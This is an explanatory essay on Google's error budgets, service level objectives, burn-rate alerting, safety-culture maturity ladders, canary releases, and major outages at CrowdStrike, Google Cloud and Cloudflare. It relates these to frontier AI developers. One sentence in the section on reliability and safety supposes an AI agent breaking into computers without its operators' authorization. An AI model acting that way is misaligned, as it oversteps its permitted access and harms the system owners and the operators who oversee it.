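# Error budgets and other industrial mechanisms for trading development speed against reliability

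## The conflict between releasing quickly and staying reliable

An error budget is a stated amount of failure that a software team may cause in a set period. The team may release changes freely until the budget is used up, and then releases stop. Engineers at Google introduced it to settle a dispute that tends to arise wherever one group builds a product and another keeps it running. Nuclear power, banking and drug development have similar mechanisms. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar dispute, with more at stake than a website outage.

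The conflict starts with how companies judge product developers and operators. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, developers are judged largely on how fast they ship, which gives them reason to release new code as quickly as they can. Operators, who respond when something breaks, are judged on how reliable the service is, which gives them reason to resist change. Each group also has information the other lacks, since developers see how much time and effort went into writing a change, while operators see how the service behaves once people are using it.

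Operators have good reason to be cautious. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The chapter also describes how operators set up launch reviews, which may include a check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. The list of checks can grow without limit, and many of them are worth little. Developers respond by calling a change a "flag flip" or an "incremental update" instead of a "launch", or by splitting up the product so that fewer of its features need review. Such reviews take up everyone's time and catch fewer problems than they appear to.

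Much of the arguing is over how much testing is enough, how often to push new code, and how long to run a canary release, in which a small share of traffic gets the change first. Most teams reach an informal balance. Google observes that people can rarely prove that this balance is the best one, and that it may only reflect which engineers negotiate better.

### Site reliability engineering and the case against 100%

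In 2003 Ben Treynor Sloss joined Google and took charge of a production team of seven engineers. He had only worked as a software engineer, so he designed the team the way a software engineer would want it to work. The approach became site reliability engineering (SRE), a term that Google credits to him. A conventional operations team does much of its work by hand and has to grow with traffic. Site reliability engineers write software to replace the manual work, and Google caps their operational duties at half their time. Work above the cap goes back to the product developers, which gives them a reason to build systems that are easier to run. In Google's interview *In Conversation*, Treynor Sloss says his engineers may also transfer away from a badly built system. If enough of them leave, the developers have to operate it themselves, a threat he says he uses all the time.

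Treynor Sloss (2017) argued in *Tenets of SRE* that 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything. Users reach a service through a laptop, a home network, an internet provider and a power grid, which together fail far more often than a good service does. Google's engineers measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. A service that fails one request in 100,000 therefore fails at most a tenth as often as the user's connection, and users cannot tell if the company eliminates those remaining failures.

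Making a service more reliable is expensive. Google reports that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it, and engineers who work on reliability are not building anything new. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million, where every request is worth the same. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of requests, worth $900. If the improvement costs more than that, the company loses money by making it.

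The right target then depends on the product, what its users will be happy with, and what alternatives they have. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower availability target for the site than for its business products because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more.

Treynor Sloss allows two exceptions to his argument, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. He does not explain why, but the argument seems to hold only if users cannot tell the service's failures from others, such as those of their home network, and if each failure does little harm. A pacemaker meets neither condition, because nothing masks its failure and the patient can die. The argument applies to other products only as far as they meet both conditions.

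### What a team measures

A *service* is software that a company keeps running for people to use over a network, and a *release* is any change to the running service, whether a new feature, a new configuration or a repair. Webmail is one example of a service. Each time someone opens an inbox or sends a message, their phone or computer sends the service a request. Suppose the service receives 2.5 million requests a day.

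The team picks a *service level indicator* (SLI) to judge how well the service is doing. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines an SLI as a carefully specified quantitative measure of some aspect of the service. For webmail, this could be the share of requests answered correctly, which measures *availability*, the extent to which people can use the service when they want to. Some companies measure availability by the share of time the service is up, but Google mostly counts requests, because a service spread across the world is nearly always up somewhere.

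The *service level objective* (SLO) is the target that the team sets for the indicator over a period. If the objective is for 99.99% of requests in a day to succeed, the webmail service can fail 250 of its 2.5 million requests and still meet it. If the objective is measured as uptime instead, 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of downtime in a year. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective permits, or 1 minus the SLO.

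A good deal of judgment goes into these numbers, though they look objective. A team that counts errors at its own servers will miss a page that loads badly on the user's phone. An average can hide the worst cases. Google gives the example of a service that answers a typical request in about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests take 20 times as long. A count of failed requests also gives a new customer's failed sign-up the same weight as a failed background check for new mail that nobody was waiting for.

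Google's engineers acknowledge that a failure can cause harm, loss of trust, lost revenue or bad press, and that some of these are very hard to measure. To keep the problem manageable, they count unplanned downtime instead, which leaves out how much damage each failure does.

### Reliability and safety

Downtime is a reasonable measure of *reliability* (doing what the specification requires) but a poor measure of *safety* (not causing harm). Google's chapter illustrates the difference, though it does not use these terms. If a contacts application sometimes fails to show profile pictures, that is a nuisance, and engineers would fix it quickly. But if the application shows one user's private contacts to somebody else, Google's engineers consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while they find the fault.

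In the second case, the application may be answering every request promptly, and a simple indicator would count each answer as a success, but the remedy reduces availability to zero. A service can therefore meet its objective while doing harm, and the safe course can be to miss the objective badly. With a pacemaker, safety and availability mostly coincide, because the patient is safe only while the device works. This isn't true of most software, so a team that watches only availability may not find out which kind of failure it has.

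AI models make the gap wider. A *frontier AI developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It releases a model to the public through a chat application or an interface that other companies build into their own software. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and cannot recall them afterwards. A model can also do damage without a public launch, because staff use new models internally to write code and do research, often before any customer has seen them and sometimes with access to the company's own systems.

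Some of these developers' failures are ordinary outages, like webmail going down. Others injure one person at a time, as when a model gives someone bad medical advice. In the most severe cases, a model might give competent help to someone planning a biological attack, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) might break into computers without its operators' authorization. Some researchers and company heads think future models could cause an irreversible catastrophe, while others think this unlikely. The developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a company will require at each level of model ability, mainly address these most severe risks. The failures that are worse than outages may not show up as downtime, because a model that fully and accurately answers a request for help with a weapon has, in the narrow sense, performed reliably.

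### Acting before a loss

For harm of this sort, it matters a great deal whether a company acts before or after the first loss. People who study industrial accidents have terms for this difference. An international advisory group on nuclear safety introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Westrum (2004), in *A typology of organisational cultures*, sorted organizations by how they handle information, an idea he first proposed in 1993. A pathological organization hides information and punishes people who bring bad news. A bureaucratic one tolerates these people but may ignore what they report. A generative one trains people to bring bad news and investigates failures.

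Patrick Hudson, a safety researcher at Leiden University who worked closely with Shell, extended these types to five. He renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added a reactive and a proactive stage, partly so that people in industry would recognize the terms. Dianne Parker and colleagues later developed the description of the stages from earlier literature and interviews. Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* presents the stages as a ladder that an organization climbs one rung at a time. The last column of the table follows a hypothetical flaw through the stages. An engineer notices that the webmail service could, under unusual load, show one user's contacts to another, though it has not yet done so.

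| Stage | How the organization behaves | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | People care mainly about not getting caught | Managers discourage the engineer from mentioning it |
| Reactive | People do a lot about safety after each accident | The team fixes it once contacts have leaked |
| Calculative | Managers run formal systems for known hazards, with audits and risk calculations | The team fixes it if it fits a category on the list and scores high enough |
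| Proactive | People look for the problems that remain and work on them before an incident | The team fixes it and searches for others like it |
| Generative | Safety is part of how everyone does every job | Designers look for such flaws from the start, without an instruction to do so |

A proactive organization finds and corrects hazards before they cause losses, where a hazard is a condition that will lead to a loss if circumstances turn bad. The step from calculative to proactive is the hardest to see from outside, because a calculative organization may have an impressive safety record and extensive paperwork. Hudson recalls oil industry audits in which the auditors counted fire extinguishers to see whether the site met the legal requirement, but checked only indirectly whether it was safe. He still thinks an organization cannot skip the calculative stage, since a proactive one uses the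 same systems. He also warns that an organization that has struggled to become proactive can easily slip back, especially when things are going well.

The ladder is a descriptive model, and researchers dispute how much it measures. In *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications that used ladders of this type, 28 of them derived from Westrum's. Eighteen reported no check of whether the method gives consistent results (reliability) or measures what it claims to (validity). The reviewers also object to the idea of steady progress up the ladder, since attitudes to safety can improve and relapse over short periods. They cite a study of a Norwegian oil and gas platform in which a questionnaire and a qualitative investigation produced very different descriptions of the same culture.

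A later review, *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, found little improvement. Of the twelve new models it found in studies from 2021 onwards, five had been tested for reliability and two for validity. Hudson's own evidence is suggestive at best. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell sharply at Shell after 1985, but he notes that in one company a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured workers to restricted duties, so their injuries no longer counted as lost time.

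It would therefore be unwise to treat a company's rung as a measurement. The distinction between reactive and proactive is still useful for judging a single mechanism, because outsiders can often check what must happen before the mechanism requires anyone to act. A mechanism that requires action only after a loss is reactive, however refined its measurements, while one that requires people to act on a hazard before it has hurt anyone is proactive.

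The operators' launch review is partly proactive and partly reactive. It takes place before a release, but its checklist is drawn up from past outages, so it can stop only repeats of them and not new kinds of fault. Responding to small failures can also be both. A webmail service that drops 300 requests has already suffered a trivial loss, but a team that stops releasing at that point may well prevent a day-long outage. This works as long as the small failures and the large one have causes in common, but a release that leaks private contacts may produce no failed requests before the leak.

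## How Google's error budget works

An error budget lets teams decide how fast to release by comparing a service's measured reliability with its target, the SLO, instead of arguing about it. As Google describes the procedure, product managers set the SLO, usually for a quarter, and the monitoring system measures how reliable the service is. The remaining budget is the amount by which measured reliability exceeds the SLO. Releases continue while some budget remains. When it runs out, releases halt and the developers work on testing and resilience.

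The procedure gives each group only part of the decision. Product managers choose the reliability target because their job is to understand the users and the market. Operators can no longer block a release merely because it worries them, and developers can no longer get one through by arguing well. A monitoring system, rather than either group, measures reliability against the target. Google calls this system a neutral third party. The calculation is neutral, but people still choose what the system measures.

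In its simplest form, the rule either allows releases or stops them. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and a thermostat that turns a heater fully on or off is another example. Google thinks subtler versions work better, such as slowing releases or reversing recent ones when the budget is nearly gone.

### A worked example

Google Cloud's *alerting on budget burn rate* gives the budget as a count of events:

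error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of eligible events in the period

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) calculates the error budget for a mobile game whose servers receive 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. With an SLO of 99.9%, the budget is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 failed requests.

Suppose the requests arrive evenly, at about 1,490 an hour. On day 1 the developers release a change that makes a fifth of all requests fail, and it is reversed after an hour. About 300 requests have failed, which is 30% of the budget. About 700 permitted failures remain, so releases continue. On day 15 a faulty configuration takes the whole game offline for half an hour, and about 740 more requests fail. The total for the past four weeks is now about 1,040, which is over the budget, so the team stops releasing.

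The freeze ends when the count for the past four weeks falls below 1,000. If nothing else fails, that happens on day 29, when the first incident drops out of the window and leaves a count of 740. Either incident alone would have stayed within the budget. A single total outage of a little over 40 minutes would have used the whole budget and caused a four-week freeze.

The length of a freeze therefore depends a good deal on how the team defines its window. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, compare a rolling window, like the one in the example, with fixed calendar months. With calendar months, a team that overspends on day 1 stops releasing for the rest of the month, while a team that overspends on day 28 may not have to stop, since the budget resets before its next release. They prefer the rolling window because users have no reason to care which day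 of the month it is. They would also wait until about 20% of the budget has come back before releasing again, so that a minor fault does not immediately restart the freeze. The game would pass this test on day 29, with 26% of its budget available.

*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) recommends a window of whole weeks, because a 30-day window may contain four or five weekends, and weekend traffic often differs from weekday traffic. However, Google's guidance on alerts uses 30 days, so the next calculation does too.

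### Burn rates and alerts

Engineers watch the burn rate so that they can act before the budget runs out. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as how fast the service uses its budget relative to the SLO. It is the current error rate divided by the permitted error rate. With an SLO of 99.9%, a steady error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. At an error rate of 0.2%, the burn rate is 2 and the budget lasts half as long. The game's bad release, with 20% of requests failing, had a burn rate of 200.

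If traffic is steady, a service that burns at rate B for t hours, in a period of T hours, spends a share f of its budget:

f = B × t / T, and therefore B = f × T / t

A 30-day period has 720 hours. The team decides how much of the budget it is willing to lose before somebody responds, and the formula gives the burn rate at which to raise the alarm. The table shows the three levels Google recommends as a starting point. A page interrupts the engineer on call immediately, and a ticket can wait until the next working day.

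| Budget spent | Time taken | Burn rate | Error rate at an SLO of 99.9% | How long a full budget lasts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6 | 0.6% | 5 days | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 / 72 = 1 | 0.1% | 30 days | Ticket |

In the game, the top alert level would have paged an engineer about four minutes after the bad release, when the average error rate over the past hour passed 1.44% and only 2% of the budget was gone. Most of the errors in the example occur in the remaining 56 minutes, so the same budget covers far more bad releases if the team can reverse them quickly.

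Google adopted several alert levels after finding problems with simpler schemes. An alert that sounds whenever the error rate reaches 0.1% over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day in a service that was meeting its target. An alert set only for a loss of 5% of the error budget in one hour requires a burn rate of 36. A service burning at 35 would never trigger it, yet would use up its budget in 20.5 hours. At each level, Google also checks a second window, one-twelfth as long as the main one, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

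Even the refined version fails for two kinds of service. The first is a service with little traffic. If it receives only ten requests an hour, one failed request puts the hourly burn rate at 1,000 and uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget, which permits seven failures. An engineer is then paged for what may be a passing network fault. Google suggests remedies such as generating artificial requests, pooling small services, or lowering the target. The second is a service where each request is valuable and cannot be retried. A company might want to investigate every failure of such a service, and Google concedes that in this case the alert comes too late.

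Very strict targets leave little time to respond to an outage. A total outage exhausts a monthly error budget of 0.001% in 26 seconds, which is less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a measurement. Google therefore designs such services to make a total outage extremely unlikely, for instance by releasing each change to 1% of users first. An outage limited to those users would take 43 minutes to exhaust the budget.

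### The example policy

An error budget has an effect only once people agree on what happens when it runs out. Thurgood's two-page policy for the game sets out such an agreement, and Google offers it for other teams to copy. The policy aims to protect customers from repeated failures to meet the target and to give the team a reason to balance reliability against new features. Thurgood presents it as permission to work only on reliability when the data justify it, not as a punishment, and he describes halting change as undesirable.

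If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, including changes to data, until the service is back within its SLO. The team may still release security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, for which everyone drops other work.

The release freeze applies regardless of who caused the failures, but the cause determines what the developers can work on during the freeze. They must work on reliability if their own code or a procedural mistake made the game exceed its error budget, or if the incident review finds a way to make the game less dependent on another service. They may keep building features, but not release them, if the cause was a company-wide network fault or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. They may also do so if the failures affected nobody the SLO covers, such as failures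 caused by load tests or hired security testers.

Google's policy corrects for misclassified errors. If the monitoring missed failures that would have broken the budget, the team has to act as if the budget were broken. If it counted failures that no user experienced, the team may continue working on features. The first rule stops a team from staying within budget by defining errors too narrowly.

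A network outage counts against the error budget even if the team did not cause it, so it reduces the number of releases for the rest of the quarter. Google's book on the subject reports that the whole team supports this because everyone shares responsibility for uptime. Users would want this too, since a bad release would add to the problems the network had already caused them.

A second set of rules applies well before the budget is gone. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a postmortem, a written review of what went wrong, and must give the highest priority to at least one fix for the root cause. The game's first incident, which used 30%, would require a postmortem even though releases continued. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must include a highest-priority item to address it in the next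 quarter's plan. Google's quarterly plans are open to the rest of the company, and teams answer for them. These rules are more about prevention than the freeze is, because teams must look at a cause while the service is still meeting its target.

When people disagree about how the error budget is calculated or what it requires, they take the matter to the chief technology officer, who decides. The officer is outside both teams but is a senior executive of the same company, with the same interest in shipping products.

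Thurgood justifies the freeze on the grounds that Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* reports a similar share. In a sample of thousands of incident reviews from 2010 to 2017, new software versions triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%, or 68% together. A freeze removes these triggers but leaves others, such as changes in user behavior (9%) and hardware faults (2%). The figures do not include how many changes went through without trouble, so a team cannot use them to estimate the risk of its next release.

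### How strictly Google applies it

Some of Google's other published advice is softer than the example policy. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) applies a policy from one of Google's own operations teams to hypothetical incidents. The policy has four thresholds. At the first, an automatic alert warns the operators. At the second, they ask the developers for help. They block releases only at the third, when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. At the fourth, when the 90-day budget is also gone and the cause is still unknown, they ask the company's executives to assign more engineers.

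One of the incidents is an outage in which half of all requests fail for an hour. With an SLO of 99.9%, this uses about 70% of a 30-day budget. The service in the example already loses half its budget to routine errors, so it has exceeded its budget. Releases still continue if the engineers quickly find the cause and judge a repeat unlikely. Tipton and Bramley explain that this is deliberate, because the policy "errs on the side of development velocity". If nobody can find the cause, releases stop after a week and resume when someone finds it or when the outage leaves the 30-day window.

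This is sensible because a past failure matters to the next release mainly as evidence about what will go wrong again, and a fault that engineers have understood and repaired is weaker evidence than one they cannot explain. But the decision again depends partly on someone's judgment that a type of fault is rare enough or repaired well enough, and the error budget was supposed to end arguments of that sort.

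Another incident shows how slowly the policy can act. A release raises the error rate to 0.15%, a burn rate of 1.5. A ticket reaches the operators after about 5 days, and they call in the developers after 7. The developers misdiagnose the cause, and their first fixes, which reach users on day 16, do not help. By then they cannot easily roll back, because two weeks of daily releases have followed the faulty one. Releases stop on day 20, and the executives hear about the incident on day 60.

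Hilton and colleagues describe a freeze as a last resort. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features could instead agree to split its time evenly between features and reliability work until the service recovers. It could also pay for spare capacity, or appoint one person to study the incidents and recommend changes that the business has promised in advance to make. If developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and then reach users all at once. For this reason, Google expects unusually many failures in the week after a holiday freeze.

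An error budget policy can also include a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze, for instance before a company conference. Using one should have serious consequences, and the team should treat it as a failure and hold a postmortem. This is probably wiser than pretending that exceptions will never happen. But it gives the right to override the freeze to the people under the most pressure to launch, and the company decides how serious the consequences are.

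### The target as a maximum

Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A team with a target of 99.99% wants to exceed it, but not by much. On this view, leftover error budget is a sign that the team was too cautious, since it could have used that budget to add features, simplify old code or cut running costs.

A service that is too reliable can also endanger the services that depend on it. Google's Chubby service lets programs on many machines coordinate, for example by locking a resource so that only one of them can use it. According to McCoy and Forsgren, Chubby failed so rarely that the owners of other services began to build on it as if it would never fail. When it did go down, those services stopped working properly and the public noticed. Google's operators now make sure Chubby meets its availability target without exceeding it. If, in a given quarter, no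 real failure has brought availability below the target, they take the service down themselves. Google lists such planned outages among the ways to keep users from relying on more than it has promised.

Google Cloud describes a similar case involving a set of servers meant only for testing. The support team had one business day to respond to a fault, so the servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to look at them. Experimental services came to rely on them anyway, some of these services became critical, and a few hours of downtime caused consternation across the company. Google now switches the servers off on purpose once a quarter.

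A planned outage is the part of the scheme closest to proactive safety. The hidden dependence on Chubby is a hazard state, in which nothing has failed yet but damage will follow when Chubby does. Engineers can take Chubby down at a time they choose, find out which services depend on it, and repair them. They can do this because a short outage does little harm and ends when they switch the service back on. Google's engineers have since moved further in this direction. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on safety engineering, which aims to anticipate outages that can happen without any single component failing.

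A stricter internal target also gives a team some warning before it breaks its contract with customers. McCoy and Forsgren suggest aiming for 99.95% internally when the contract promises 99.9%. The team then runs out of its own budget and has to respond when it has used half of what the contract allows.

### Self-policing, and the right to loosen the target

Google's most ambitious claim is that the error budget makes the development team, in effect, "self-policing". Google argues that developers can take more risks when the budget is large, but will themselves ask for more testing or slower releases when it is nearly gone, since another failure would stall their own launch.

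An error budget would be a considerable improvement over the launch reviews that developers used to evade. Developers know which of their changes are risky. Reviews give them a reason to hide this, while a budget gives them a reason to hold back the risky changes so that the others can be released. Operators only have to monitor total errors, so they do not have to inspect each release.

The incentive depends on developers believing that the freeze will happen. Google says the outcome relies on the operators "having the authority to actually stop launches if the SLO is broken". McCoy and Forsgren also want a written policy backed by management, and agreement among product managers, developers and operators that the target is worth defending. Without that authority, using up the budget doesn't force a halt to releases, so self-policing by developers can supplement an outside power to stop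 releases but cannot replace it. Self-policing is also weaker where many teams release into the same service and share one budget, because a careless team can use up what careful teams saved.

According to the same chapter of Google's book, a team that is having trouble launching features may choose to loosen the SLO, which enlarges the budget. In the game, changing the SLO from 99.9% to 99.8% raises the budget from 1,000 failures to 2,000. The 1,040 failures that caused the freeze are then 52% of the budget, so releases can restart that afternoon without any repairs.

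There is a good case for allowing the reliability target to change, because it is an estimate of what users need and the first estimate is often wrong. A target that is too strict delays features without protecting anyone. McCoy and Forsgren let every party argue for a change. Operators may ask for a looser target if they can meet the current one only through heroic effort, and developers may ask for one if repairs slow their releases too much. A product manager may ask for a tighter target if many users would have a bad experience before the budget forced a repair.

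Evidence that users are content is a reason to loosen a reliability target, whether or not a launch is waiting. A blocked launch shows that the target is delaying development, but not whether users need it. Google describes loosening a target when it blocks a launch, and does not require evidence about users first. If a team loosens its target whenever the target gets in the way, the target only reflects the team's recent performance and does not constrain it. The market partly corrects this for commercial services, because unhappy users can leave.

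### Evidence on enforcement

It is easier to find out what companies' policies require than whether they really stop releasing. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 people interested in software development and operations for Google and the publisher O'Reilly. Of these, 46% used SLOs, and about 90% of those took some action when they missed one. For 55% the only consequence was internal and non-disciplinary, and 31% gave all their customers credit towards the service.

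The survey did not ask about error budgets, so none of this shows how many companies freeze releases. "Internal action" could mean a month without launches or an item on a meeting agenda. Other answers suggest that many companies had adopted the terms before the practice. Twelve percent of those with SLOs set their strictest one at 100%, which leaves no error budget, and 54% did not review their targets regularly. Some results are also unreliable. The reported shares of people who never, sometimes and often meet their targets add up to 116%.

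GitLab, which runs a software development platform, sets a target of 99.95% in its *Engineering Error Budgets*. This allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days, and GitLab tracks budget use separately for each product group. A group that exceeds its budget must commit to reliability work, and feature development becomes "secondary" but does not automatically stop. If a group exceeds its budget for three months in a row, the company may restrict its feature work further.

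GitLab's rules also allow a group an exception if its repairs are planned but not yet funded, or if a significant business goal temporarily takes priority and site reliability is not directly affected. A director of product and a senior infrastructure manager must both approve it. One group that needed room for long-term engineering work got a target of 99.79%, or about 85 minutes of failure in 28 days, roughly four times the standard allowance. GitLab states the reason openly and gives a review date in April 2026, which makes the exception much easier to challenge than an undisclosed one.

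Neither source reports how many freezes teams imposed, shortened or overrode. Together with Google's advice to treat a freeze as a last resort, they suggest that an error budget often gives managers a strong reason to change priorities, and less often stops launches outright. That can still be valuable, because a product manager who wants to launch after the budget is spent has to ask for an exception, and somebody has to take responsibility for granting it.

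### When an error budget works

Several features of Google's services make this kind of control possible, and most of the difficulties above arise where one of these features is missing.

An error budget works only if failures are frequent enough to measure. The game can lose 1,000 requests in four weeks, so a rise from 10 failures a day to 50 shows up quickly and probably reflects a real change in reliability. A service allowed only seven failures a month gives a much noisier signal. If a failure happens once in ten years, a team can keep releasing for a long time with a full budget and learn almost nothing about whether its releases are safe.

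Each failure also has to be small compared with the budget. The team adjusts its pace of releases according to how much budget is left, so an incident that uses all of it at once gives the team no chance to adjust beforehand. Large incidents are the standard objection to error budgets even in ordinary software, and Google responds that it relies on design and canary releases to prevent them.

Engineers must see failures soon after they happen and be able to undo them. The alert four minutes into the game's first incident is useful because someone can then restore the previous version. The slow fault that Tipton and Bramley describe was visible within days, but by the time anyone understood it, it could no longer be undone. Reversibility also matters for how failures are counted. In a rolling window, failures drop out of the count after four weeks and the team gets its allowance back. This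 is reasonable when a player could not log in one evening and has since forgotten about it, but it would make no sense for an injury, which does not heal just because a month has passed.

Finally, the people who set the target must themselves be harmed when the service misses it. A product manager who allows too many failures loses users and revenue, and this is the main thing that stops managers from loosening the target until it is meaningless. The safeguard doesn't work when the failures mostly harm other people. For example, if a fault in a webmail service lets spammers send messages through it, most of the recipients have accounts elsewhere, so the product manager could double the budget for that kind of failure and lose almost no customers.

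## Release gates and staged rollouts

Companies rely on release gates to keep one bad change from using up the whole error budget at once, which the budget alone cannot prevent. A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it reaches more users or a further stage of development. A large service usually has several gates in a row, and a change reaches more users after passing each one, so engineers can find a fault while it affects few users.

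### How a change reaches users

Suppose the webmail developers write a feature that suggests contacts as the user types an address. Automated tests first run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Another developer then reads the code, and if the feature is large, operators review the launch as a whole. Next, the developers make a canary release to perhaps 1% of traffic for a day. If the canary looks healthy, they begin a progressive rollout, raising the share in steps until everyone has the new version.

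Teams also use feature flags and automatic rollback alongside these gates. A feature flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off without a new release, so developers can install the code everywhere but switch the feature on for employees first. Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement, such as the error rate, passes a limit the team chose beforehand.

| Stage | What engineers can catch | What they are likely to miss |
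|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Faults that somebody thought to test for, including repeats of old ones | Inputs and conditions that nobody anticipated |
| Code and launch review | Design mistakes, privacy problems, too few servers | Faults that appear only under real traffic |
| Canary release | Common faults under real traffic | Rare faults, slow ones, and any that the canary's users do not trigger |
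| Progressive rollout | Problems of scale, such as an overloaded database | Faults that take longer to appear than each step lasts |
| Feature flag | Trouble with one feature, which they can then turn off by itself | Faults in code that the flag does not control |
| Automatic rollback | Any fault that pushes a chosen measurement past its limit | Harm that no measurement covers, or that nobody can undo |

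Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and blocks attacks on them, combines most of these stages. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new software handles employees' traffic first and then a growing percentage of customers' traffic, starting with free users. Each team must define in advance which measurements indicate success, how the rollout proceeds and what to do if it fails. A control system checks the measurements at each step and automatically reverses the release if they fall short. Cloudflare releases software this way several times a day, so a series of gates need not be slow. Free users encounter more of the faults, which is probably acceptable when the usual fault is a page that fails to load.

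A rough formula gives the harm from a faulty change:

failed requests = requests per hour × share of users exposed × failure rate × hours to detect and reverse the change

The webmail service handles 2.5 million requests a day, or about 104,000 an hour, and an SLO of 99.99% permits 250 failures a day. Suppose a change makes a fifth of requests fail and engineers reverse it after an hour. If everyone has the new version, about 20,800 requests fail, which is 83 days' allowance. If only a 1% canary has it, about 208 fail, and the service stays within that day's allowance. If the canary is rolled back automatically after five minutes, about 17 fail. Like the error budget, the formula leaves out how bad each failure is.

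### What a canary can detect

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a canary process: a way to deploy the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that acts on that judgment. The rest of the service acts as a control group, so a busy day or a network fault affects both groups and does not count against the new version.

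A small canary may not receive enough traffic for anyone to make that judgment. A 1% canary of the webmail service handles 25,000 requests a day. If a fault affects each request independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n requests fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Requests that fail because of the fault | Expected failures in a one-day canary | Chance of at least one | Failures a day after full release |
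|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | Almost 100% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 2.5 |

A fault that hits one request in 10,000 would use the service's whole error budget after a full release, but the canary has an 8% chance of running for a day without hitting it. For a 92% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault, the team would have to run the canary for 100 days. Releasing the change to everyone would give the same chance in one day, but users would then find the fault.

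These figures overstate how well the canary detects faults, because a healthy service sometimes fails too. Suppose webmail normally fails one request in 20,000, half of what its SLO allows. A healthy canary then has 1.25 failures a day on average, and one with the one-in-10,000 fault has 3.75. If the team stops a rollout whenever the canary has four or more failures in a day, it stops about 4% of harmless releases and catches the fault only about 52% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more faults but delay more good releases. Google wants a canary process to catch faults without stopping good releases, while Cloudflare lets some of its teams set stricter limits and accept the false alarms that result. Engineers can detect a fault more reliably when it leaves a distinctive trace, such as an error message they have never seen before.

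In a 2018 talk that New Relic summarizes, Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič described planning a canary as a balance among its duration, its size and the measurements the team watches. A longer canary gives better data but delays the release, while a larger one represents users better but harms more of them if the change is bad. However, shrinking the canary doesn't always reduce the harm. If engineers need ten failures to recognize a fault, about ten requests fail before they do, whether the canary gets 1% of traffic or 10%, and the smaller canary takes ten times as long to produce those failures. The smaller canary helps mainly because fewer requests fail while the engineers reverse the change.

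### Changes that went around the gates

Changes that reached everyone at once triggered several of the worst recent outages. These statistical limits played no part, because the faults were obvious as soon as they took effect.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Besides new versions of the software, it sends out small files called Rapid Response Content, which tell the software what new attack techniques to look for. It released one of these files to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2024). Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* reports that the file made the software read memory outside its permitted range. The software could not handle the resulting error, so Windows crashed.

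Such files had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2024) that Rapid Response Content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That is correct, but the file still crashed the computers. A small canary would very probably have exposed the fault, because crashed computers are hard to overlook. Reversing the change was much harder than detecting it. About 99% of Windows installations were back online on July 29, ten days after the outage, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

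Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 is more troubling because the faulty code had passed a staged rollout. Google had added a check to Service Control, the system that authorizes requests and enforces customers' usage limits, and released the check region by region. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty code never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. On June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region, and Cyber Security News reports disruption of up to seven hours.

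The code had been live for two weeks by then, and for all that time the system was in a hazard state, in which one ordinary piece of bad data could cause a global outage. No failed requests revealed this. According to a Google statement reported in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, a feature flag would have let engineers turn on the check gradually, starting with internal projects, and they would have caught the fault in staging.

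Cloudflare had two such outages within three weeks. Cloudflare (2025) traced the one on November 18 to a file that lists the traits its software uses to tell automated visitors from people. A database query regenerates the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. That morning, engineers changed database permissions, which made the query return duplicate entries. The software that routes traffic accepted at most 200 traits, well above the 60 or so it normally used, and failed when the longer file exceeded that limit.

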